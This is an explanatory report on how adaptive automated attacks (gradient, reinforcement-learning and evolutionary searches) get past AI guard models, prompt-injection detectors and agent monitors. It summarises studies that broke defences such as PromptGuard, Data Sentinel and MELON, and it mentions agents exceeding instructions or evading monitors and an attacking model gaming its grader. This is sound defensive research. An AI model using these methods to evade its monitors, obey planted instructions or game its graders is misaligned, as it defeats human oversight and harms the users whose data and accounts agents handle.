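# Adaptive automated attacks on AI guard models and monitors

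## What are guard models and monitors, and what is an adaptive attack?

A guard model is an AI model that classifies another AI model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not. A monitor checks the work of an AI agent, which is a language model that can take actions such as browsing the web, running code, sending email and editing files. The monitor reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a research note from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

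Developers add guard models and monitors because they cannot guarantee that the main model will behave as intended. But these are also neural networks that make mistakes. Anyone who can try many inputs can search for those mistakes, and software can automate the search. How often the search succeeds and the resources it takes directly affect how far people can rely on one AI system to oversee another.

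### A harmful request and a planted instruction

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and also uses the same model as an agent on its customers' email. A user asks the chatbot for help with building a weapon. An input guard reads the message before the chatbot does. No reply exists yet, so the guard can only classify the request, using the message and perhaps the earlier conversation. If the message passes and the chatbot answers, an output guard reads the reply. If it flags the reply, the system sends a stock refusal instead.

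A single guard model can check both the user's input and the chatbot's output. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, describes one such model, Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from a language model with eight billion parameters. It also names the category of rule that unsafe content breaks. Another guard, WildGuard, checks the user's query for malicious intent and the reply for safety risks, and also checks whether the chatbot refused. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, among the strongest guards in commercial use, also check both inputs and outputs.

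An output guard can act before the reply is finished. The guard in *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the chatbot's probabilities for each next word fragment to estimate how likely the finished reply is to be unsafe, and it can stop the reply after the first ten fragments. This matters for services that show text as the model produces it, because a guard that runs only at the end would flag words already on the screen.

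A prompt-injection detector is a guard model that looks for instructions planted in the web pages, emails or files that an agent reads. For example, a customer might ask an agent to summarise this morning's email, and one of the emails might contain a line from a stranger telling the agent to send a confidential file to an outside address. An input guard that reads only the customer's request would miss this, because the request is harmless. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), developers build many detectors by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Such a detector usually receives the email without the customer's request, which makes it harder to tell a planted instruction from the many ordinary ones in office email.

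If the detector passes the email and the agent obeys it, the monitor is the last safeguard. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a language model reviews the agent's tool calls and their outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while it works), or both. In this case the monitor has evidence that the other safeguards lacked, an outgoing message with an attachment that the customer never asked for. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, acknowledges that monitors with this access still miss some misbehaviour.

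Some monitors check an action before the agent carries it out and can block it, while others review the record afterwards. IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, reported that the monitor OpenAI ran on its internal coding agents reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and passed suspicious cases to people. In the email example, the company would learn about the file from such a monitor, but only after it was gone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system OpenAI had by October 2026: probes that read the model's internal activations, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

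Monitors also have to deal with cases that involve no outsider, such as an agent making a mistake, exceeding its instructions or pursuing a plan that nobody approved. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. When the agent itself is the source of the trouble, it may also have a reason to get past the monitor. Guard models mostly face human attackers, and nearly all of the measured evidence on adaptive attacks concerns them.

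### From a score to a flag

A guard model does not produce a bare yes or no. Underneath, it produces a number, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a configurable guard platform, gives the arithmetic. The guard's first output word is either "safe" or "unsafe". The network assigns each word a raw score, $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$, and the system turns the two into a probability:

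$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The operator picks a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the system flags the text if $p_{\text{unsafe}} \geq \tau$. If the raw score for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the raw score for "safe", $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is about 0.88. The system would flag that text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and blocks more harmless traffic. Take 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and an imaginary guard with these results:

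| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged (of 100) | Bypass rate | Harmless messages flagged (of 9,900) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10% | 297 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3% | 1,485 | 15% |

The bypass rate is the share of harmful attempts that the guard fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it wrongly flags. Because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, a false-positive rate of 3% means that about three in four flags fall on innocent users. At the lowest threshold, more than nine in ten do. An operator with paying customers therefore can't lower the threshold much, and a bypass rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

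Guards and monitors often flag harmless text or miss what they were built to catch. When AISI built a monitor to catch models cheating on its tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on cases that people had found by hand. Some guards rely on suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a stress test in which Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite wrongly flagged more harmless text as the number of words typical of prompt injections in it increased, while the paper's own guard flagged none of it.

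An attacker tries to lower the score. The message at 0.88 has to fall below 0.5 while remaining useful to its sender, but it does not have to become harmless. The defender can respond by lowering the threshold, with the drawback shown in the table's last column. Nasr and colleagues found that this response has limits for injection detectors. Many of the planted texts that got through looked so ordinary that no detector could have flagged them without also flagging much more harmless text.

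### Two kinds of attack and two ways to count success

The weapon request, once the user has reworked it to get an answer, is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give the user help that its developer forbids. The planted email is a prompt injection, an attack in which a third party's text redirects a model away from its user's task. A user who jailbreaks a model works against its developer, and the harm usually falls on the public. The victim of a prompt injection is the user, who may lose private data or have an agent delete files or send messages in their name.

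Researchers measure success against these defences in two ways, which papers often conflate. Bypass rate is the share of attempts that a guard misses. Attack success rate is the share that pass every defence and also achieve the attacker's goal. If an attacker sends 100 reworded versions of the weapon request and the input guard misses 60, its bypass rate is 60%. Suppose the chatbot then refuses 35 of those 60, the output guard stops 15 of the 25 replies, and 4 of the remaining 10 are too vague to help anyone. Only 6 of the 100 attempts succeed, so the attack success rate is 6%.

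A high attack success rate implies that each guard in the path missed at least that share of the attempts, but a high bypass rate does not imply that many attacks succeeded. Rewording a message to get it past a guard can also remove the content that made it dangerous, or garble it so much that the chatbot cannot follow it. Few detector papers measure both rates. Nasr and colleagues single out one, on a detector called Data Sentinel, for testing whether an attacker can evade the detector and redirect the model at the same time.

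Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an attack achieved its goal, and its judgments can be wrong. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists problems with this approach. Many graders count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even when the reply is harmless. An attack strong enough to fool a guard may also fool the grader, which then records the attack as a failure. In the extreme case, a defence uses the grader as its output filter, so it blocks every reply the grader would count as a success and gets a perfect score.

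### What the attacker knows

A tester fixes a static attack in advance, without regard to the defence being tested. It is typically a published collection of prompts that worked on an earlier model. An attacker designs or optimises an adaptive attack against a specific defence. Adapting requires feedback, which is whatever the attacker learns from each attempt. The number of attempts allowed is called the query budget.

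Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which give the attacker different quality feedback. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the score. This is realistic for any guard whose developer publishes its parameters, as Meta does with Llama Guard. An attacker with access only to scores submits text and gets back a number such as 0.88, which is enough to tell whether the latest attempt came closer than the one before. An attacker with access only to the final output sees an answer, a refusal or a bare label. Ordinary customers have this level of access, and they may not even be able to tell whether the guard or the chatbot refused.

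Security researchers nonetheless assume by default that the attacker knows the design. The convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who argued in 1883 that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system, so long as the key remains secret. A test that relies on the attacker's ignorance is a poor measure of a defence's strength, because the attacker could learn the design at any time through a leak or from captured equipment.

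The principle is harder to satisfy with a guard model than with a cipher. A cipher's owner can change its key in a minute, but the closest thing a guard has to a key is its trained parameters, and replacing those means training again. Nasr and colleagues also set no limit on the attacker's computing power, arguing that a defence is not secure in the way cryptography is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. That is the right standard for deciding whether a defence is sound, but it doesn't measure how much the defence hinders an attacker with less knowledge and money, which an operator also has good reason to care about.

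### The precedent of adversarial images

Researchers had already faced this problem with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but a classifier mislabels it. After many failed attempts to make classifiers immune, researchers tried to detect the altered images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and bypassed all of them.

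Their method began with the standard recipe for altering an image. Write $x$ for the original and $x'$ for the altered version, and search for the $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

The first term keeps the change small. The loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and the constant $c$ balances the two terms. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector uses this objective as is. Carlini and Wagner rewrote the loss to be low only when the classifier was wrong and the detector didn't flag the input, then ran the same search.

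One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know it existed. When the attacker targeted the defended model directly, the attack succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion than before. Keeping the detector's details secret gave little protection. When the attacker trained a substitute on half of the data, attacked it, and tried the resulting images on a detector trained on the other half, 98% still worked.

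The detector that was hardest to defeat switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the answers varied. The first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The failure was traced to a badly chosen loss function, and replacing it raised the attack's success rate to 98%, although the changes to colour photographs had to be about five times larger (and were still invisible to people). If testing had stopped after the first attack, a weak defence would have been reported as a fairly strong one.

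Researchers increasingly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but the tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of new defences whose inventors had tested them this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had gone through such a test. Often the inventors had reused an attack that broke another defence without adapting it to their own.

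Researchers largely stopped testing defences adaptively when they turned to language models, mainly because attacks became harder to search for. An image attack has a clear goal, a limit on how much each pixel may change, and smooth gradients to guide the search. Text is made of discrete words, any input is allowed, and, as Rando and colleagues point out, nobody can write "harmful" as a formula to optimise. The early automated attacks were slow and needed a lot of computation. One popular gradient method uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of twenty word fragments. People writing attacks by hand often did better. So researchers proposing new defences tested them on fixed lists of known attack prompts, or ran a generic automated attack with little computation.

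Jain, Hartmann and Li observe in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, that most safety benchmarks still use attacks collected before the evaluation begins. In their 21 test scenarios, attacks succeed 0 to 1% of the time counting only the attacker's first move, before it has seen any response to adapt to. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had been published with attack success rates near zero.

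## How do automated attacks search for a guard's mistakes?

An automated attack on a guard model is a loop. A program proposes inputs, scores each by how close it came to working, keeps the best, and uses them to decide what to propose next. Nasr and colleagues found these four steps (propose, score, select, update) in most adaptive attacks on language models, including those carried out by hand. For the weapon request that scored 0.88 on an input guard with a threshold of 0.5, the program might submit eight rewordings, get back scores between 0.74 and 0.93, and write eight more based on the two that scored lowest. It repeats this until a version scores below 0.5 or the query budget runs out.

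Computer scientists study such loops as black-box optimisation, the search for a good input to a system whose workings the searcher cannot see. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) describes the general form of these algorithms, which keep a probability distribution over possible inputs, draw an input, learn its value, and revise the distribution before drawing again. An algorithm that never revises the distribution is just sampling at random. The theory counts queries instead of computing time, which suits attacks on a deployed guard because queries are the part of the attack that the operator can see and limit.

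### Twenty yes/no features

Suppose an input has 20 features, each either present or absent, and a guard passes exactly one of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. If the guard returns a score that rises with each correct feature, an attacker can find that combination in 21 queries. The attacker submits any combination, then changes one feature at a time, keeping the change if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls. This takes one query for the first submission and one for each feature. The minimum is lower still. According to *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012), the number of queries needed with such a score grows only as $n/\log n$ for $n$ features.

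Now suppose the guard returns only pass or fail. Each failure rules out one combination and gives no hint about the others. The attacker can do no better than try them in some order without repeats, which takes on average

$$\frac{2^{20}+1}{2} \approx 524{,}000$$

queries. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that no hill-climbing or evolutionary method can beat this bound, however clever its design. Nor does raw computing power help much. An attacker who can make a thousand times as many pass/fail attempts can handle only ten more features. With the score, ten more features take ten more queries.

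Real guards fall between these two cases. Many different wordings get past them, and if one candidate in a thousand passes, an attacker with only pass/fail feedback needs about a thousand attempts. Real scores are also less informative than the one in the example, because the effect of one word depends on the others. A search can get stuck at a wording that any one change would make worse.

An operator can hide the score, but the attacker may be able to make a substitute. Nasr and colleagues found that their search became random when it received only a success-or-failure result, so they had a second language model read the target's response and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses a model that compares two attempts and estimates which is more likely to succeed. These substitutes can be misleading. In one of Nasr and colleagues' runs, the attacking model found that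 it could earn a high score by repeating a string many times, although that score did not measure the strength of the defence.

### Gradients, reinforcement learning and evolution

Gradient-based attacks work from the model's parameters, so they get the richest feedback but need the most access. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023. At each step it uses gradients to shortlist replacements for the fragments of a short string, tries them, and keeps the best one. GCG is the method that needed 256,000 queries for one string. It is also unreliable, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while replacing a fragment is a larger change whose actual effect may be quite different. Nasr and colleagues recommend methods that work directly on text.

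Gradient attacks have improved because language models now write the algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave a coding agent 33 published attack methods and a scoring script, and the agent repeatedly wrote and tested new variants without human help. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guard model from OpenAI. The best published method got 48% of 40 harmful requests past the guard. The best methods from the agent's two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it, although each run developed its methods on a single request. Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning existing ideas, and agents that started with only GCG did much worse. An attacker can use this approach only against guards whose parameters they have.

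Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that work. It needs no access to the target's parameters, but it does need some successes or a reward for partial progress. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, explain why. Their training method has the attacking model write a group of $K$ attempts and learns from the differences between them. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

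$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

A group of ten attempts has a 65% chance of including at least one success when one attempt in ten succeeds on average, and a 1% chance when one in a thousand does. If no attempt succeeds, the attacking model learns nothing. For example, the attack success rate stayed at 0% when Yin and colleagues trained a small attacking model directly against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra.

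They got around this by training the attacker against easier models first. After training on GPT-5-nano and then on Luna, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of test cases against Terra. The choice of first model mattered a great deal. Starting with GPT-5-nano led to a success rate of 87.5% against Luna, while starting with the weaker GPT-4o-mini led to 1.4%, because attacks learned on GPT-4o-mini almost never worked on Luna. A robust model is therefore protected partly because the attacker has no successes to learn from, but only if there is no suitable easier model to train on first.

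In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained the attacking model during each attack to adapt it to one request and one target. With 120 attempts per request, it succeeded on an average of 72.4% of requests across four target models, compared with 55.9% for the same attacker without retraining. On one target where they allowed more attempts, the attacker without retraining needed about 17 times as many to match the retrained one.

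This supports the lesson of the 20 features, but feedback helps only an attacker that can make good use of it. Two older methods that show the attacking model its past attempts and their results, but never retrain it, averaged under 15% on the same test, far below blind repetition. The quality of the feedback also mattered. On one target, Hu and colleagues' method scored 66% with its full reward and 46% without the part that estimates how fully the reply meets the request, slightly below the 49% from blind repetition.

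Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates, alters the promising ones, and discards the worst. It can work with any score. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* describes an early form, in which a program made random edits to a string and kept those that raised the probability of a compliant reply. This worked on models that exposed such probabilities, but the Claude models did not, so attacking them required other methods.

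In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 version, a language model writes the alterations. It reads past attempts with their scores and the target's responses, then suggests eight new candidates. Using a language model reduced the number of queries more than any other change did. The search stopped after at most 800 queries, about a 300th of GCG's total. A language model proposes sentences that might work, whereas a random edit usually produces nonsense. Nasr and colleagues tried two evolutionary algorithms and concluded that the choice between them mattered little.

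| Family | Feedback it needs | Cost in published attacks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model's parameters | 256,000 queries for one short string with GCG, usually on the attacker's own hardware | 30% to 80% against one open guard, depending on the algorithm |
| Reinforcement learning | Some successes, or a reward for partial progress | 120 attempts per request in Hu and colleagues' test; a long training run for a reusable attacker | Fails completely if every early attempt fails; strong once trained |
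| Evolutionary, with a language model | Any graded score, including another model's opinion | At most 800 queries per scenario in Nasr and colleagues' test | 69% of 29 scenarios, with large differences between runs |

The query counts are not directly comparable, because a defender never sees the queries that an attacker runs on a private copy of the guard but could notice 800 unusual messages from one customer.

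People were still the better attackers in 2025. In each of the 29 scenarios in the table, at least one participant in Nasr and colleagues' contest succeeded. By July 2026, an automated attacker had done better than people in another test. The attacking model in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) trained by reinforcement learning against a group of defending models, which trained at the same time to resist it, so it had to find new attacks as they improved. In scenarios outside its training, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. That 13% isn't comparable with the human result from the 2025 contest, which pooled hundreds of people and counted any success. But the training took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, far more than most attackers could afford.

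### Getting past the guard and still reaching the goal

An attacker has to satisfy two conditions at once. *DualBreach* (2025) counts a jailbreak as successful only if it passes the guard and also draws a harmful reply from the model behind it, within a fixed query budget. If $g(x)$ is the guard's score for input $x$, $M(x)$ is the model's reply and $h$ measures how harmful that reply is, the attacker needs

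$$g(x) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad h(M(x)) > \eta$$

where $\tau$ and $\eta$ are the two thresholds. A common approach is to add the two aims into one objective, much as Carlini and Wagner did when they attacked an image classifier and its detector together. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) sets out this attack on its own defence, in which a small model answers each request first and the system checks that answer for signs of harm. The objective has one term for getting a harmful reply from the main model and another for keeping the small model's reply harmless. The gradient version has a practical obstacle: it must build the input from word fragments that both models use. An operator can make this harder by choosing a small model with a different vocabulary. The obstacle disappears for attacks that work on whole sentences.

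The second condition protects more when it conflicts with the first. In the 20-feature example, suppose the guard checks only features 1 to 10 and the model's reply depends only on features 11 to 20. The attacker can then satisfy both conditions without a trade-off. But if the guard passes only inputs without feature 7, and the model gives a useful reply only to inputs with it, no search can succeed because no input meets both conditions.

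The conflict is strongest when the guard judges the very thing the attacker wants. For example, a reply containing complete weapon instructions would have to hide its meaning from an output guard and still be usable by the attacker. *Virus* (2025) found a similar conflict in a setting where a customer uploads data to retrain a model and a guard screens the data first. When the researchers altered harmful training examples only to get them past the guard, the resulting model's harmfulness score was 14.1, slightly lower than the 14.4 they got by simply mixing harmful examples with harmless ones. They suspect that the alterations changed what the model learned from the examples. This result does not show that a search would fail if it also aimed to keep the examples harmful.

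Prompt injection involves much less conflict between evading the detector and redirecting the model. An instruction to forward a file can be worded like an ordinary office request, and it does not have to look harmful for an agent to obey it. Data Sentinel's designers had tested their detector for both conditions, but Nasr and colleagues' attack evaded it and redirected the model every time.

The two conditions also affect how to read published results. The 80% in *Claudini* is a bypass rate, because the test had no chatbot behind the guard. The harmful request stayed in plain words beside the optimised string, so a chatbot could probably still have understood it, but it might have refused. An attacker who can tell whether the guard or the chatbot refused can work on the two conditions separately, which becomes more important when an operator stacks several guards.

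### Attacks that carry over to other models

All these methods assume that the attacker can see the result of each attempt, but someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's email usually can't. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the realistic case, in which the attacker doesn't know the agent's design, its defences or the user's task, and never sees the agent's output. Such an attacker has to rely on transfer, which means finding an attack on one model and using it on another. They search on a model they own, which gives them full feedback without querying the target.

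Even imperfect transfer can save an attacker many attempts. Suppose the attacker has solved the 20-feature problem on a private guard, and the target's correct combination differs in two features. The attacker tries the known answer first, then changes one feature at a time, then two at a time. With only pass/fail feedback, this takes about 117 attempts on average, compared with 524,000 without the known answer.

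Strings from gradient searches transfer poorly to other models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks that had worked on a small open model against two closed ones. Strings from GCG, a gradient method, succeeded 2.0% and 2.7% of the time, while the paper's own method, which produces readable text, succeeded 64.0% and 71.3% of the time. A newer gradient method in *TAO-Attack* (2026) succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its rates on three more recent models were low.

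Most transfer studies test chatbots and agents, and there is less evidence about transfer between guards. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested 50 gradient-optimised strings on Llama Guard 3, all of which had fooled a guard built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Some lowered Llama Guard's score, for example from 0.99 to 0.81, but none pushed it below the threshold. In a separate test, strings optimised against two classifiers together brought 11 of 20 prompts below the threshold on both, compared with 3 of 10 when the strings were optimised against only one. Guards of different designs may thus make different mistakes, which hinders an attacker who can practise on only one of them but offers less protection if the attacker can practise on both.

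Attacks tend to transfer better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often a prompt injection that hijacked one agent also hijacked others. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, transferred 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern among open models and recommends practising attacks on larger ones.

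Robustness does not fully explain how well attacks transfer, though. The attack in *David vs. Goliath* (2026) succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1 without adaptation but was much less successful on other model families, and Llama 4 refused more often under attack than it did normally. Optimising prompts too heavily on the practice model may also reduce transfer. In *JailBound* (2026), the most aggressively optimised prompts transferred less well than others, which suggests that they had exploited quirks of the practice model. Transfer rates in that study were lowest for closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

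Skill at attacking transfers to new targets more reliably than any single attack does. According to *DACE* (2026), a trained attacking model starts with better guesses about what might work, then benefits from searching against the new target. OpenAI's attacker practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office before attacking the real one. On the real machine, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

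Yin and colleagues tested their Terra-trained attacker on six models that were not used in its training. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 21.8% of cases against the most resistant model and 95.4% against the least resistant. The same attacker model without training had a success rate of almost zero against all six. Training the attacker further raised its success rate against one of the six, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released version 1.3, which it described as more resistant to prompt injection, but the attacker still succeeded in 73.9% of cases with no additional training.

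## How much worse do detectors do when the attacker adapts?

A detector that stops nearly every attack on a published list may stop very few once an attacker optimises against it. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass all eight of the agent defences they tested, with an attack success rate consistently above 50%. In a larger study, released in October 2025 and later presented at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of them with an attack success rate above 90%.

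### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies and universities, chose twelve defences that cover four techniques. Three add instructions to the main model's prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three retrain the main model on examples of attacks. Four are guard models that classify text separately from the main model. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, look for injections with a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

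The study excluded agents that fix their plan before reading any outside content, because attacks on them are bound to fail in most of its scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, but excluding them means the study does not show that every published defence would break.

The four kinds of attacker were gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and people. Not every defence faced all four, because the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work against each one. The guard models and MELON faced evolutionary search and human attackers, and Data Sentinel faced reinforcement learning. Only one defence faced gradient search.

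Most of the agent tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, calendars, chat and travel bookings. Each scenario pairs a task from the user with a goal for the attacker, such as sending a message to an outsider. The researchers used 80 scenarios and skipped the banking ones, which they considered less realistic. They tested jailbreaks with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For Data Sentinel and one of the retrained models, they used the same text-processing tests as the inventors of those defenses.

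Each defence was evaluated on roughly its original test, so the results do not rank the defences against each other. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 100% of the time against two of the retrained models, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, but success meant getting answers to harmful requests from Circuit Breakers and getting StruQ to print a particular phrase. Comparing static and adaptive attacks on the same defence is more useful. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. For two of the defences that add instructions, it rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The researchers checked every attack by hand to make sure it had not merely fooled the automated scoring.

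### Four guard models

Three of the guard models, from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and an academic group (PIGuard), are small classifiers built on BERT. The fourth is Model Armor, a commercial service from Google. The evolutionary search received each detector's confidence score and decision after every attempt and also had access to the agent's actions, so the results apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

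Nasr and colleagues report these results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Detector | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
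| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

An adaptive attack counts as a success if the search found at least one working injection for the scenario within 800 attempts. The 94% for PromptGuard is therefore the share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded, not the share of attempts that got past it.

PIGuard is the clearest example of how misleading a static test can be. It blocked every attack that used the benchmark's standard template but failed in 71% of scenarios when the attacker adapted. Adaptation could not make PromptGuard and Model Armor much worse, because the standard template already worked almost as often with them as without them.

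PIGuard was the most resistant of the four, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. Protect AI's detector was just as disruptive. It mistook some of the benchmark's secrets for attacks and removed them, so the researchers excluded those scenarios from its results because the attacker could not have stolen the secrets.

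The agent's model also affected the results. With GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the static template never worked, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Adding PromptGuard left the search's success rate at 75%, while Model Armor reduced it to 56% and PIGuard to 49%. PIGuard did help, lowering the rate by 26 percentage points with GPT-5 Mini and 29 with Gemini, but someone who saw only the static template's 0% success rate with GPT-5 Mini and PIGuard might have credited the detector with far more.

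### Two detectors with a hidden test

Data Sentinel shows incoming text to a second language model and tells it to repeat a secret word and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably taken control of it, so the system flags the text. Data Sentinel was trained against a simulated attacker, and the Data Sentinel paper reports that it missed almost no injections, even in tests with handwritten adaptive attacks and with GCG, the gradient method.

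Nasr and colleagues gave the protected model one task, such as judging whether a review was positive, and had the attacker try to make it detect spam instead. After training with reinforcement learning, the attacker got past Data Sentinel every time. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence. The successful attacks were hard to detect because their text blended the new task into the old one without openly contradicting it.

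Early in training against Data Sentinel, the attacking model's simple attempts all scored poorly. Midway through, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. A tester with a smaller budget could easily have stopped before then and concluded that Data Sentinel was secure. Against other defences, the attacking model's score rose more gradually.

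MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the tool output, not the user, so MELON flags it.

The evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, even though the attacking model had no information about the defence. The search happened to find injections that took effect only in the normal run. When the researchers gave the attacking model full details of MELON's design, it soon learned to produce such injections deliberately, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by only 19 percentage points.

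### People against the search

More than 500 people took part in the human contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They faced 40 challenges across a range of models and defences. In each, they wrote text that appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read the text. Software decided whether the attack had worked, and human judges handled appeals. The contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was running. They could revise and resubmit their text, and shorter successful texts earned more points.

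According to Nasr and colleagues, the contestants beat every challenge. They produced 69 successful injections against MELON and hundreds against the guard models. Most submissions failed, but the success rate is a poor measure of a defence. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions worked against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.8% worked with PromptGuard protecting it. The rate was higher with PromptGuard for five of the six models compared. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how much practice they had.

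MELON seemed to hinder human attackers. In its scenario, their success rate fell for five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. So a defence can make most attempts fail and still not stop a determined group.

On the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. Pooling the contestants favours them, because the search had only one run at each combination. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contestants' advantage may therefore have come mostly from the variety of their ideas. For a developer, the more important result is that people found successful attacks in about nine scenarios where the search found none. These scenarios would have looked secure to a developer who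 tested only with the search.

### Why ordinary-looking text gets through

Successful injections often looked like routine business text, such as a note from an organiser, a reminder of company policy or an entry from an internal system. The search also tried codes, foreign languages and unusual formats, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. Known strategies were enough because an injection that imitates an ordinary office request contains few signs that a detector could use to identify it.

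Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails that contain a genuine request, such as confirming a meeting or updating a file. An attacker adds ten emails with requests in the same style. If the detector cannot tell the two kinds apart, a threshold low enough to flag nine of the ten planted emails will also flag about 900 of the genuine ones, so about 99% of the flagged emails will be false alarms. Raising the threshold until the office can work normally lets nearly all the planted emails through.

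An attacker who can see the detector's score will tend to end up with text that looks more like the harmless text in the detector's training data. The detector learned from known attacks, so it gives high scores to candidates that resemble them, and the attacker's search discards those candidates.

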